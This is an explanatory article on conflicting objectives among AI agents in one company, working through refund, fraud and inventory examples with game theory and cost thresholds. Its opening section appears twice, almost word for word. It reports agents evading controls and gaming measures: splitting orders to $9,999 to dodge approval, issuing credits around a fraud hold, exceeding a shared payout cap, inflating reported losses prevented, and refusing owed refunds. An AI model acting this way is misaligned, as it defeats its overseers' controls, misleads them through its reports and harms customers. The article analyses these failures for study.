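# Conflicting Objectives Among AI Agents Inside One Organisation

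## What it means for AI agents in one organisation to have conflicting objectives

Companies that automate their work with AI agents usually give each agent one job and one measure of success. Two agents can then both do well by their own measures while one undoes the other's work. Suppose a customer of an online shop complains that a parcel arrived damaged. The service agent, which the shop scores on satisfied customers, grants a credit of $30 within a minute. The fraud agent, which the shop scores on losses prevented, finds that the account is nine days old and has already received two credits, and it freezes the money. The customer now has a message promising $30 and an account that will not pay it out, though neither agent has malfunctioned. (This case is constructed, as are the others in this section that have no named source.)

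An AI agent is software that pursues a goal in several steps, choosing actions and observing their results. Today it usually runs on a large language model, a program trained to produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, counts a program as an agent only if it runs in a loop of planning, acting and observing. That definition would exclude fraud software that scores a transaction once and stops, but "fraud agent" here includes such software because it can still undo a service agent's work.

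*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word principal for the person or group on whose behalf an agent acts. An agent's local objective is the goal or measure that people use to instruct, train or judge that agent. The organisation's objective is what the organisation wants overall, including meeting its legal duties to customers. An objective conflict occurs when an action that serves one agent's local objective harms another's.

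An agent's local objective comes from its assignment, regardless of which model it runs on. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, gives the hypothetical example of two copies of Anthropic's model Claude, one prompted to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book one to Copenhagen. It is hard to say in advance whether the two would cooperate or compete, because a prompt gives an agent a goal but rarely specifies how much else the agent may sacrifice for it.

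### Four forms of conflict

Conflict is easiest to see when two agents reach opposite decisions on the same case. For example, one agent might approve a refund that the other refuses, when only one of those decisions can take effect.

Agents can also compete for a limited resource without disagreeing about anything. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of appointment slots, which the agents of well-resourced users might monopolise. In *EAIR*, a study of agents in simulated companies, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) describe one product team's agents repeatedly securing processor quota, legal-review slots and budget while equally valid requests from other teams wait. They exclude cases where heavy use matches recorded need.

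In other cases, two agents steer one shared system towards incompatible states. For example, a cost agent shuts down idle servers, while a performance agent starts spare ones so that pages load quickly. Even when servers are plentiful, the number running cannot be both low and high, so the two agents may keep reversing each other's changes.

Conflict is hardest to spot when one agent's action indirectly worsens another agent's measure. For example, a marketing agent sends out a discount code that raises sales but also prompts questions that lengthen the service agent's queue. *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (2026) measures this kind of cancellation with an index of conflict, defined as one minus net effect over total activity. If three activities change system reliability by +3, −2 and −1, the net effect is 0 and the total activity is 6, so the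 index takes its maximum value of 1. The manager responsible for reliability sees a lot of work and no progress, although each activity may be effective on its own. With effects of +3, +2 and −1, the index would be 1 − 4/6, or one third.

### What is not an objective conflict

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether cooperation is wanted and whether the agents have the same objectives. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict is when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between firms that should compete on price.

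Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment in which two AI models failed to coordinate even though both were trying to let an ambulance through. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to yield by moving left, following an Indian convention. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

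Agents have a common goal in this sense only if they rank outcomes the same way, which identical instructions do not guarantee. If two sales agents are each told to "maximise your own sales", their objectives conflict whenever a customer will buy from only one of them.

A rough test of this distinction is to give both agents the same information and see whether they still disagree. If they do, their objectives conflict; otherwise, the problem was miscoordination. The terms are not settled, though. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which cites Hammond and colleagues, classifies agents working at cross-purposes under miscoordination without addressing whether their goals differ.

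Collusion between agents in a company looks like good cooperation. Ma and colleagues describe a procurement agent and a budget agent that fast-track each other's requests while putting every other department's through the full checks. A compromised agent is a separate problem. If a service agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in an email and the fraud agent responds with a freeze, the system is working properly, and the remedy is better security.

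A single agent with contradictory instructions, such as to refund generously and to keep refunds under two per cent of sales, is also not a case of conflicting objectives between agents. That agent has to trade the two off within a single decision, and its owner can find both instructions in one prompt. If the instructions were split between two agents, each prompt would look fine on its own.

### Two good choices and a bad result

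Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others choose, explains how the damage happens. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a game by its players and their strategies, payoffs and information. The table below is a constructed example in which the players are the two agents from the shop. Each cell gives the service agent's score, the fraud agent's score and the value to the organisation, in that order.

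| | Fraud agent sends doubtful cases to review | Fraud agent freezes at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Service agent checks the claim first** | 3, 3; organisation 6 | 1, 4; organisation 4 |
| **Service agent credits at once** | 4, 1; organisation 4 | 2, 2; organisation 1 |

An instant credit closes the complaint, so it raises the service agent's score whatever the fraud agent does (from 3 to 4, or from 1 to 2). A freeze counts as a loss prevented even when the customer is honest, so it raises the fraud agent's score by the same amounts. Each agent therefore has one best choice, and together these choices lead to the bottom right-hand cell. That cell is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent can raise its own score by changing its action alone. The organisation gets 1 instead of a possible 6 because it bears costs that neither score includes, such as losing honest customers.

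Both agents would score higher in the top left-hand cell, but they will not stay there. Hao and colleagues measure the incentive to leave a joint plan by the deviation gain, the most that one agent can add to its own reward by departing from the plan while the others keep to it. In the top left-hand cell, the deviation gain is 1 for each agent.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome from which someone could gain without anyone else losing, so the equilibrium counts as conflict. However, their definition is based only on the agents' payoffs. In the bottom left-hand cell, where the agents score 4 and 1, neither could do better without the other doing worse, so the outcome would not count as conflict. Yet the organisation's score, the third number, is still two points short of its best, and that is the number that matters most to a company.

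Now give both agents the organisation's payoff. Checking becomes the service agent's best choice in either column (6 against 4, or 4 against 1), review becomes the fraud agent's best choice in either row, and the problem is gone. A partial change can be enough. Hao and colleagues write a mixed motive as

payoff = α × own score + (1 − α) × shared score,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the agent's own measure. If the fraud agent sends cases to review, checking is worth 6 − 3α to the service agent and an instant credit is worth 4. Checking wins as long as α is below two thirds, and the same holds for the fraud agent's choice of review. The exact fraction means nothing outside this invented table (which also assumes that one scale fits all three numbers), but a company need not abolish local measures to change what its agents do.

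Agents that share a payoff can still make worse decisions when one lacks information another has. Suppose a customer has proved her identity to the service agent, but the fraud agent cannot see that conversation and estimates a 30 per cent chance that her account has been hijacked. For an honest customer, review is worth 6 to the organisation and a freeze is worth 4, as before. For a hijacked account, review is worth 0 and a freeze is worth 5. The expected value of freezing is then 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3, and the expected value of review is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2. The fraud agent therefore freezes the account, which is the right choice given its information, but in seven out of ten such cases the customer is honest. With full information, it would review honest customers and freeze only hijacked accounts, for an expected value of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7.

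The agents can close that gap by communicating, and the common payoff helps here too. Hammond and colleagues observe that agents with the same preferences have no incentive to mislead each other. By contrast, a service agent scored on customer satisfaction would gain by vouching for every customer, so the other agents could rely less on what it told them.

### Why one owner does not guarantee one goal

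Even if giving every agent the organisation's payoff works well, companies may not do it. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents are most likely to share goals when a single principal deploys them to solve a task jointly. Most companies do not automate that way. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, note that business units tend to automate their own domains independently. The people who write the fraud agent's instructions work in the fraud department and are responsible for its figures. Reid and colleagues, whose framework classifies systems by who governs the agents, acknowledge in their 2026 study that even divisions or teams within a business may have divergent interests.

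Departments also have to rely on proxies for what the company wants. They cannot score an agent every day on the firm's long-term health, so they score it on complaints closed or losses prevented. An employee usually knows when meeting a target would be absurd, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an agent does not know an organisation's standards of conduct unless someone supplies them, and that it faces no real consequences for breaking them.

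Each agent also sees only part of the situation. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of this in a simulated company where five service agents (for support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation) dealt in turn with the same customer. Each agent could pay compensation up to its own limit, and a shared cap applied to the customer's total. Across ten models, the combined payments broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs, and every model broke it at least once. Under stronger performance pressure, the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often.

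The agents had access to that history throughout, so they lacked information partly because they did not look it up, and the pressure of the measure made this worse. This was a simulation with an artificial customer, and the five agents were not opponents, but it shows that permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result without any agent breaking its own limit.

*Safe and Policy-Compliant Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI* (2026) formulates the owner's problem as choosing all the agents' actions together to maximise the sum of their utilities, provided that the joint action obeys company policy and the combined risk stays under a limit. Policy includes rules such as approval chains, which no agent can verify from its own action alone. Writing the problem this way does not yet solve it. Maximising the sum is the right goal only if the agents' utilities add up to what the organisation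 wants. They do not in the payoff table, where the two agents' scores total 4 in the cell where the organisation gets 1.

In 2025, Reid and colleagues named the general problem "mixed motive dynamics". They list it among six ways a multi-agent system can fail, even though they assume that one organisation controls every agent. The other five are unreliability, garbled communication, shared blind spots, deference to a mistaken consensus and poor models of what other agents know or intend. Mixed motives cause trouble even among competent agents, because an agent may advance its own metric at the organisation's expense.

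Their invented example has a stock agent that maximises the share of orders the shop can fill and a cash agent that minimises money tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent builds up three months of reserves, and the cash agent delays its purchases. The stock agent then marks everything as critical. The cash agent starts requiring the chief financial officer's approval for any order above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and alternates between shortages and surpluses, while both agents meet their targets.

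Reid and colleagues classify a similar-looking case differently. A forecasting agent predicts a 300 per cent surge in demand for old games consoles. The inventory agent orders large numbers of them just as the pricing agent raises prices by 250 per cent, and nobody buys. They attribute this to the agents' failure to model each other. I think this classification holds up even if the pricing agent pursued margins and the inventory agent did not, because an inventory agent that knew the new price would have ordered less without compromising its own objectives.

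## What it means for AI agents in one organisation to have conflicting objectives

Companies that use AI agents usually give each one a single job and a single measure of success. Two agents can then both do well by their own measures while one undoes the other's work. Suppose a customer of an online shop complains that a parcel arrived damaged. The service agent, which the shop scores on customer satisfaction, grants a $30 credit and tells the customer. The fraud agent, which the shop scores on losses prevented, then freezes the credit because the account is nine days old and has already received two others. The customer can't use the promised credit, even though neither agent has malfunctioned.

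An AI agent is software that pursues a goal in several steps, choosing actions and observing their results. Today it usually runs on a large language model, a program that produces text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a program as an agent only if it plans, acts and observes in a loop. Their rule would exclude fraud software that scores a transaction once and stops. Such software can still undo a service agent's work, so "fraud agent" here includes it.

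*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" for the person or group an agent acts for. An agent's local objective is the goal or measure that people use to instruct, train or judge that agent. The organisation's objective is what the organisation wants overall, including meeting its legal duties to customers. An objective conflict occurs when an action that serves one agent's local objective harms another's.

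An agent's local objective comes from its assignment, whichever model it runs on. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, gives the hypothetical example of two copies of Anthropic's model Claude, one prompted to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book one to Copenhagen. It is hard to predict whether the two would cooperate or compete, because prompts seldom specify how much else an agent may sacrifice for its goal.

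### Four forms of conflict

Conflict is clearest when two agents make opposite decisions about the same case. For example, one agent approves a refund and the other refuses it, but only one of those decisions can take effect.

Agents can also compete for a limited resource without disagreeing about anything. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of appointment slots, which the agents of well-resourced users might monopolise. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in simulated companies, describes one product team's agents repeatedly securing processor quota, legal-review slots and budget while equally valid requests from other teams wait. The study excludes heavy use that matches recorded need.

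In other cases, two agents steer one shared system towards incompatible states. A cost agent shuts down idle servers, while a performance agent starts spare ones so that pages load quickly. Even if servers are plentiful, the number running cannot be both low and high, so the agents may repeatedly undo each other's changes.

The hardest conflict to spot is one in which an agent's action indirectly worsens another agent's measure. A marketing agent sends out a discount code, sales rise, and customers' questions about it lengthen the service agent's queue. *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (2026) quantifies this kind of cancellation with an index of conflict, defined as one minus net effect over total activity. Suppose three activities change one measure, such as system reliability, by +3, −2 and −1. The net effect is 0 and the total activity is 6,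 so the index is 1, its maximum. Effects of +3, +2 and −1 would give 1 − 4/6, or one third. At the maximum, the manager responsible for the measure sees a great deal of work and no progress, although each activity may be effective on its own.

### What is not an objective conflict

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by whether the agents are meant to cooperate and whether they have the same objectives. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared objectives. Conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents with different objectives. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between firms that should compete on price.

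A small experiment shows miscoordination between two models with the same aim of letting an ambulance through. Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to yield by moving left, following an Indian convention. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

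Agents have a common goal in this sense only if they have the same preferences over outcomes, which identical instructions don't guarantee. Two sales agents both told to "maximise your own sales" have conflicting objectives whenever a customer will buy from only one of them.

A rough way to tell conflicting objectives from miscoordination is to give both agents the same information. If they still disagree, their objectives conflict; otherwise, the problem was miscoordination. These terms are not settled, though. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which cites Hammond and colleagues, classifies agents working at cross-purposes as miscoordination, whether or not their goals differ.

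Collusion between agents inside a company can look like cooperation. Ma and colleagues describe a procurement agent and a budget agent that fast-track each other's requests while other departments' requests get the full checks. A compromised agent is a separate problem. If an attacker hides instructions in an email and the service agent follows them, the system is working properly when the fraud agent imposes a freeze, and the remedy is better security.

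A single agent can also have contradictory instructions, such as to refund generously and to keep refunds under two per cent of sales. It has to trade the two off within one decision, and its owner can find both instructions in one prompt. If the instructions are split between two agents, each prompt looks fine on its own, so the conflict is harder to spot.

### Two good choices and a bad result

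Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others choose, explains how the damage happens. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a game by its players and their strategies, payoffs and information. In the table below, the players are the two agents from the shop and the figures are invented. Each cell gives the service agent's score, the fraud agent's score and the value to the organisation, in that order.

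| | Fraud agent sends doubtful cases to review | Fraud agent freezes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Service agent checks the claim first | 3, 3; organisation 6 | 1, 4; organisation 4 |
| Service agent credits at once | 4, 1; organisation 4 | 2, 2; organisation 1 |

An instant credit closes the complaint, so it raises the service agent's score whatever the fraud agent does (from 3 to 4, or from 1 to 2). A freeze counts as a loss prevented even when the customer is honest, so it raises the fraud agent's score by the same amounts. Each agent therefore has one best choice, and together these choices lead to the bottom right-hand cell. That cell is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can raise its own score by changing its action alone. The organisation gets 1 instead of a possible 6 because it bears costs that neither score includes, such as the loss of honest customers.

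Both agents would score higher in the top left-hand cell, but they will not stay there, because each can add 1 to its own reward by leaving alone. Hao and colleagues measure this incentive by the deviation gain, the most that one agent can add to its own reward when it alone departs from a joint plan.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict, among agents whose interests partly overlap, as any outcome from which one agent could gain without another losing. The equilibrium is a conflict by this definition. However, the definition covers only the agents' payoffs, and for a company the third number, the organisation's result, matters most. In the bottom left-hand cell, where the agents score 4 and 1, neither could do better without the other doing worse, so the outcome would not count as conflict, even though the organisation is two points short of its best result.

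Now give both agents the organisation's payoff. Checking becomes the service agent's best choice in either column (6 against 4, or 4 against 1), review becomes the fraud agent's best choice in either row, and the problem is gone. A partial change can be enough. Hao and colleagues write a mixed motive as

payoff = α × own score + (1 − α) × shared score,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the agent's own measure. If the fraud agent sends cases to review, checking is worth 6 − 3α to the service agent and an instant credit is worth 4. Checking wins as long as α is below two thirds, and the same sum holds for the fraud agent's choice of review. The exact fraction means nothing outside this invented table (which also assumes that one scale fits all three numbers), but a company need not abolish local measures to change what its agents do.

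Agents with a common payoff may still lack information that other agents have. Suppose the service agent can tell from its conversation whether a customer is who she claims to be, while the fraud agent cannot see that conversation and puts the chance of a hijacked account at 30 per cent. For an honest customer, review is worth 6 to the organisation and a freeze 4, as before. For a hijacked account, suppose review is worth 0 and a freeze 5. Freezing then has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3, and review has one of 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. The fraud agent therefore freezes the account, which is the right choice given what it knows, but in 70 per cent of such cases the customer is honest. If it knew what the service agent knows, it would freeze only hijacked accounts and review the rest, raising the expected value to 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7.

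The agents can close that gap by communicating. The common payoff helps here too because, as Hammond and colleagues observe, agents with the same preferences have no incentive to lie to each other. By contrast, a service agent scored on customer satisfaction would gain by vouching for every customer, so other agents could rely less on what it says.

### Why one owner does not guarantee one goal

Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents are most likely to have common goals when a single principal deploys them to solve a task jointly. Companies often automate in a less unified way. An earlier Gradient Institute study, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), notes that business units naturally automate their own domains independently. For example, the fraud department writes the fraud agent's instructions and is accountable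 for fraud figures. Reid and colleagues' 2026 framework classifies systems by who governs the agents, but they allow that even teams within one business may have divergent interests.

The departments also have to rely on indirect measures of what the company wants. They can't score an agent daily on the firm's long-term health, so they score it on complaints closed or losses prevented. An employee will often know when meeting such a target would be absurd. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an agent, by contrast, does not automatically know an organisation's standards of conduct and faces no real consequences for breaking them.

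Each agent also sees only part of the situation. Ma and colleagues tested the effects of this in a simulated company where five service agents (for support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation) handled successive contacts from the same customer. Each agent could pay compensation up to its own limit, but a shared cap applied to the customer's total. Across ten models, the combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, and this happened at least once with every model. Under stronger performance pressure, the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often.

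The agents had access to that history throughout, so they could have looked up some of the information they were missing. The customer was artificial, and the five agents were not opponents. Still, their permitted payments added up to a forbidden total, and the payments grew when the agents were pushed harder on the local measure.

An owner can state the whole problem in one formula without having solved it. *Safe and Policy-Compliant Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI* (2026) frames the problem as choosing all the agents' actions together to maximise the sum of their utilities, while obeying company policy and keeping the combined risk under a limit. Company policy includes rules such as approval chains, which no agent can verify from its own action alone. But maximising the sum serves the organisation only if the agents' utilities add up to what the organisation wants. They don't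 in the payoff table, where the two agents' scores total 4 in the cell where the organisation gets 1.

In 2025, Reid and colleagues named the general problem "mixed motive dynamics". They list it among six ways in which a system of agents can fail even when one organisation controls all of them. The other five concern unreliability, garbled communication, shared blind spots, deference to a mistaken consensus, and poor models of what other agents know or intend. When motives are mixed, even a competent agent can advance its own metric at the organisation's expense. The category includes conflicting objectives as well as agents that shirk or withhold information, and it can lead to any of the three failures that Hammond and colleagues distinguish.

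In their invented example, a stock agent maximises the share of orders the shop can fill, and a cash agent minimises the money tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent builds up three months of reserves, and the cash agent delays its purchases. The stock agent then marks everything as critical. The cash agent starts requiring the chief financial officer's approval for any order above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and swings between empty shelves and surplus while both agents meet their targets.

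Reid and colleagues attribute a similar-looking case to agents failing to model each other rather than to conflicting objectives. A forecasting agent predicts a 300 per cent surge in demand for old games consoles. The inventory agent orders large numbers of them just as the pricing agent raises prices by 250 per cent, and the consoles stop selling. The classification looks right even if the agents had different objectives, because an inventory agent that had been given the new price would have ordered less without sacrificing any of its own objectives.

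The difference between miscoordination and conflict matters more as agents improve. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but greater capability may make conflict worse. For example, a more capable stock agent would find the $9,999 loophole sooner.

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described the firm as a coalition whose members never fully agree on its purpose. The firm survives through what they called the quasi-resolution of conflict. Each department solves its own problems according to its own goals. The firm seeks acceptable rather than optimal results on each goal, which leaves room for decisions that do not quite fit together. It also attends to goals in turn, smoothing production for a while and then pleasing customers, and spare resources absorb much of the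 inconsistency. Software agents could plausibly weaken this arrangement, because an agent that maximises its measure keeps going past an acceptable result, and two agents that run continuously pursue their goals at the same time.

### How far companies have deployed such agents

Few companies seem to deliberately connect agents across departments. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for a snapshot of mid-2026. They found that organisations have several agents but rarely design them to coordinate. They had yet to see an organisation intentionally link agents across multiple business functions through explicit protocols. Many customer-facing systems had a narrow scope. A routing agent might pass a query, with its full context, to a specialist agent, and often only one agent was active at a time. This design gives two agents few opportunities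 to conflict over the same case.

This evidence comes from conversations with a selection of firms, so it does not measure the rate of adoption. The same study also names exceptions. Coding tools already start several worker agents in parallel. The software company ServiceNow offers an agent that coordinates specialised agents across departments. Employees' assistants may interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

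Agents can also conflict without a designed connection between them. The shop's service agent and fraud agent may never exchange a message, but both can act on the same customer account. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another, even a shared file system. It is hard to establish how often such conflicts happen, because public incident databases include only harms that have become public, and companies have reputational reasons to keep quiet about failures they catch internally.

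## A refund claim judged by a service agent and a fraud agent

A customer tells an online shop that a $120 parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. The shop can't tell whether the parcel arrived, so it has to estimate the probability p that the claim is fraudulent and then pay or refuse. The example and its dollar figures are invented.

Suppose that paying a fraudulent claim costs the shop R = $120, that refusing an honest claim costs it L = $180 in lost custom and complaints, and that a correct decision costs nothing. Paying goes wrong only if the claim is fraudulent, so its expected cost is pR. Refusing goes wrong only if the claim is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p)L. The shop should refuse when

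(1 − p)L < pR, or equivalently p > L / (L + R).

With these figures the decision threshold, meaning the probability of fraud above which the shop refuses, is p* = 180/300 = 0.6.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for any two-way decision in which the two mistakes have different costs. The best decision can therefore go against the more likely explanation. In Elkan's example, a bank may rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Conversely, the shop can do better by paying a claim that is probably fraudulent. When p = 0.55, paying the claim costs $66 on average and refusing it costs $81.

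The threshold also depends on the size of the claim. Suppose refusing an honest customer costs the shop $180 in lost goodwill, whatever the amount claimed. The shop should then refuse a $20 claim only if the probability of fraud is above 0.9, but a $720 claim if it is above 0.2.

### What each agent's score leaves out

Two agents now judge the $120 claim. The shop charges its fraud agent the full $120 for paying a fraudulent claim, but only $30 of the $180 for refusing an honest customer, because the fraud department's accounts include the cost of handling complaints but not the lost business. The fraud agent therefore scores best by refusing claims when the probability of fraud is above 30/(30 + 120) = 0.2. The shop charges the service agent the full $180 for refusing an honest customer but only $20 for paying a fraudulent claim, because the rest comes out of another department's budget.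 Its threshold is 180/(180 + 20) = 0.9. The fraud agent thus treats a $120 claim as the shop should treat a $720 claim, and the service agent treats it as the shop should treat a $20 claim.

| | Counted cost of refusing an honest claim | Counted cost of paying a fraudulent claim | Refuses above | At p = 0.4 | At p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop as a whole | $180 | $120 | 0.6 | pays | refuses |
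| Fraud agent | $30 | $120 | 0.2 | refuses | refuses |
| Service agent | $180 | $20 | 0.9 | pays | pays |

The agents disagree about every claim with p between 0.2 and 0.9, even when both accept the same estimate of p. The disagreement therefore comes from their conflicting objectives, not from a lack of information.

If either agent has a veto, the shop makes the wrong decision for some values of p. At p = 0.4, paying has an expected cost of $48 and refusing $108, so a fraud agent that can block payment wastes $60. At p = 0.7, paying costs $84 and refusing $54, so a service agent that can overrule a refusal wastes $30. The overall cost of a veto depends on how p is distributed across claims. If it were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correct threshold would cost the shop an average of $36 a claim, the service agent's threshold $49.50 and the fraud agent's $60. In practice most claims are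 probably honest and have a low p, so the fraud agent's errors, which occur between 0.2 and 0.6, matter more.

The shop can fix this without charging the agents the full costs. Elkan notes that multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best decision unchanged. If the shop charges both agents $30 for refusing an honest claim and $20 for paying a fraudulent one, both have a threshold of 30/50, or 0.6. The conflict arises when it charges each agent a large share of one cost and a small share of the other.

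When the shop refuses an honest claim, it keeps $120 that it owes the customer, and somebody has to decide whether to count that as a gain. Elkan warns that all the costs in such a table must be measured from one fixed baseline, and gives the example of a table published with a well-known dataset of German loan applicants, which breaks this rule. The table lists a cost to the bank of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But turning an applicant away neither gains nor loses the bank any money, whoever the applicant is. The 1 is a profit the bank never made, so it should be recorded as a gain when the bank lends to someone who repays. With that correction, a bank that makes each of the four possible decisions once ends up 4 worse off, and a bank that lends to four good customers ends up 4 better off. The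 difference is 8, whereas the faulty table puts it at 6.

If the shop counts only cash, paying the refund costs $120 whether or not the customer is honest, and refusing costs nothing. Refusing is then never more expensive than paying, and Elkan points out that in such a case it is optimal never to pick the alternative. An agent scored on money kept therefore gains by refusing everyone, whatever the value of p. Language-model agents running simulated shops have refused refunds that they owed. Adding the $30 charge for an upset customer doesn't help, since $30 is still less than $120. Even with the full $180 charge, the shop would refuse whenever 180(1 − p) is below 120, which happens when p is above one third. To bring the threshold back to 0.6, the shop has to record the $120 owed to an honest customer as a debt, so that it counts neither paying the money as a loss nor keeping it as a gain.

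### How many honest people a filter stops

A false positive is an honest customer or transaction that a system treats as fraudulent. Official figures on false positives exist for US income tax refunds, a far bigger refund system than any shop's. Criminals file tax returns in other people's names to collect the refunds, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs automated filters to catch these returns. The filters are older screening systems, not language-model agents. They selected about 7.5 million returns in 2024 and 2025, according to TIGTA (2026), the US Treasury's inspector for tax administration. The IRS generally holds the refund on a selected return until it authenticates the return.

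Of the returns that the filters stopped, 55 per cent were legitimate in 2023 and 52 per cent in 2024, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS stops billions in identity theft refunds*, which summarises the inspector's findings. The article also reports that 2.4 million legitimate returns were stopped in 2024, or 1.4 per cent of all returns filed that year.

So about half of the filters' flags are wrong, but the filters affect about one taxpayer in seventy. Both descriptions are fair, and they differ because fraud is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 refund claims are fraudulent, and a filter catches 180 of them but also stops 2 per cent of the 9,800 honest claims, which is 196. More than half of the claims it stops are then honest, even though it clears 98 per cent of honest customers. A service department and a fraud department could each quote the figure that supports its case.

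Many of the people a filter stops can be honest without the filter being too strict, because a stopped refund can still be paid. Suppose our shop can find out the truth about a claim for $15, including the cost of the delay. Checking is cheaper than paying at once if 120p is more than 15, and cheaper than refusing if 180(1 − p) is more than 15, so it is the best choice for any p between 0.125 and about 0.92. Many claims in the lower part of that range are honest, and the shop is still right to stop them. If the check costs $60, it is worthwhile only for p between 0.5 and 0.67.

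The delay therefore matters as much as the error rate. Accounting Today's *IRS detecting more tax-related identity theft* reports that when taxpayers had to prove their identity for 2023 and 2024 returns, the IRS posted the returns within 13 days on average after they did so. The IRS also released 955,000 selected returns from 2024 and 2025 without writing to the taxpayer. Other people waited much longer. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), an independent office inside the IRS, counts more than 14 million returns that processing filters of all kinds suspended in the 2026 season. More than a million taxpayers got their refunds late, with an average wait of about five and a half weeks.

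None of these percentages transfers to missing parcels. The filters look for stolen identities, and a dishonest shopper generally uses their own.

### Refused claims and what the shop never learns

The IRS can count its mistakes because a legitimate taxpayer can come forward and prove their identity, but a customer can rarely prove that a parcel did not arrive. If the shop refuses the refund and the customer goes away, the shop doesn't know whether it has stopped a fraud or lost an honest buyer.

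If the fraud agent refuses 100 claims of $120, each with p = 0.4, it reports $12,000 of losses prevented. On average, 40 of the claims are fraudulent, so the refusals save $4,800, but turning away the 60 honest customers costs $10,800. The shop is $6,000 worse off than if it had paid every claim. The agent would still report $12,000 if it had misjudged the group and only ten of the claims were fraudulent.

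Missing outcomes also spoil the estimate of p for later claims. Even with complete records, an estimate goes out of date when the overall rate of fraud changes. Suppose the fraud agent learned from a period when 20 per cent of claims were fraudulent, and it gives a new claim p = 0.5. If the rate has since dropped to 5 per cent, the background odds of fraud have fallen from 1:4 to 1:19. The odds for this claim fall in the same proportion, from 1:1 to 4:19, so the right figure is about 0.17. The shop should clearly pay, though the fraud agent's own threshold is so low that the corrected figure is only just below it. Elkan proves the general formula for this adjustment. It holds only if honest and fraudulent claims each look the same as they did before. Data filtered by the agent's own refusals doesn't meet that condition, because the honest claims whose outcome the shop knows are mostly the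 ones that looked innocent to begin with.

The service agent can make the account records less reliable. Suppose the fraud agent puts a $120 refund on hold, and the service agent can't lift the hold but can grant goodwill credits. It gives the customer a $120 credit and closes the complaint. The shop loses $120 if the claim was fraudulent, and pays twice if the claim was honest and the hold later ends. The fraud agent's recorded losses rise, so by its own measure it should screen more tightly, either by lowering its threshold or by treating recent credits as a warning sign. But some honest customers have recent credits only because of an earlier hold. They now look like repeat claimants, so the fraud agent holds more of their claims, they complain, and the service agent grants more credits. The loop continues because each agent relies on an account history that the other has altered.

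The shop can break the loop by paying a random sample of the claims it would otherwise refuse and investigating them. For claims with p = 0.7, each test payment costs $30 more on average than a refusal, so a hundred would cost about $3,000 plus the investigations. That sample would give the share of fraud in the group to within about nine percentage points either way. Payment alone reveals little about whether a claim was fraudulent, so the shop would have to check delivery photographs or the courier's location data, and some cases would stay unresolved. The shop would also have to leave the test claims out of the fraud agent's score, because otherwise the agent would lose points each time the shop checked its judgement.

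### When the policy doesn't settle the claim

The threshold rule assumes that every claim is either honest or fraudulent and that anyone with all the facts could tell which. But return policies leave many cases unclear. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tests how language-model service agents handle such gaps in Amazon's published return policy. For example, the policy requires most goods to be returned in original or unused condition but doesn't define either term. One test customer has returned so many items that the retailer has sent a warning about abuse of the returns service. The customer now wants to return headphones tested for two hours, a charger used once and an unopened laptop cover. A fraud agent and a service agent could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether to give the refund.

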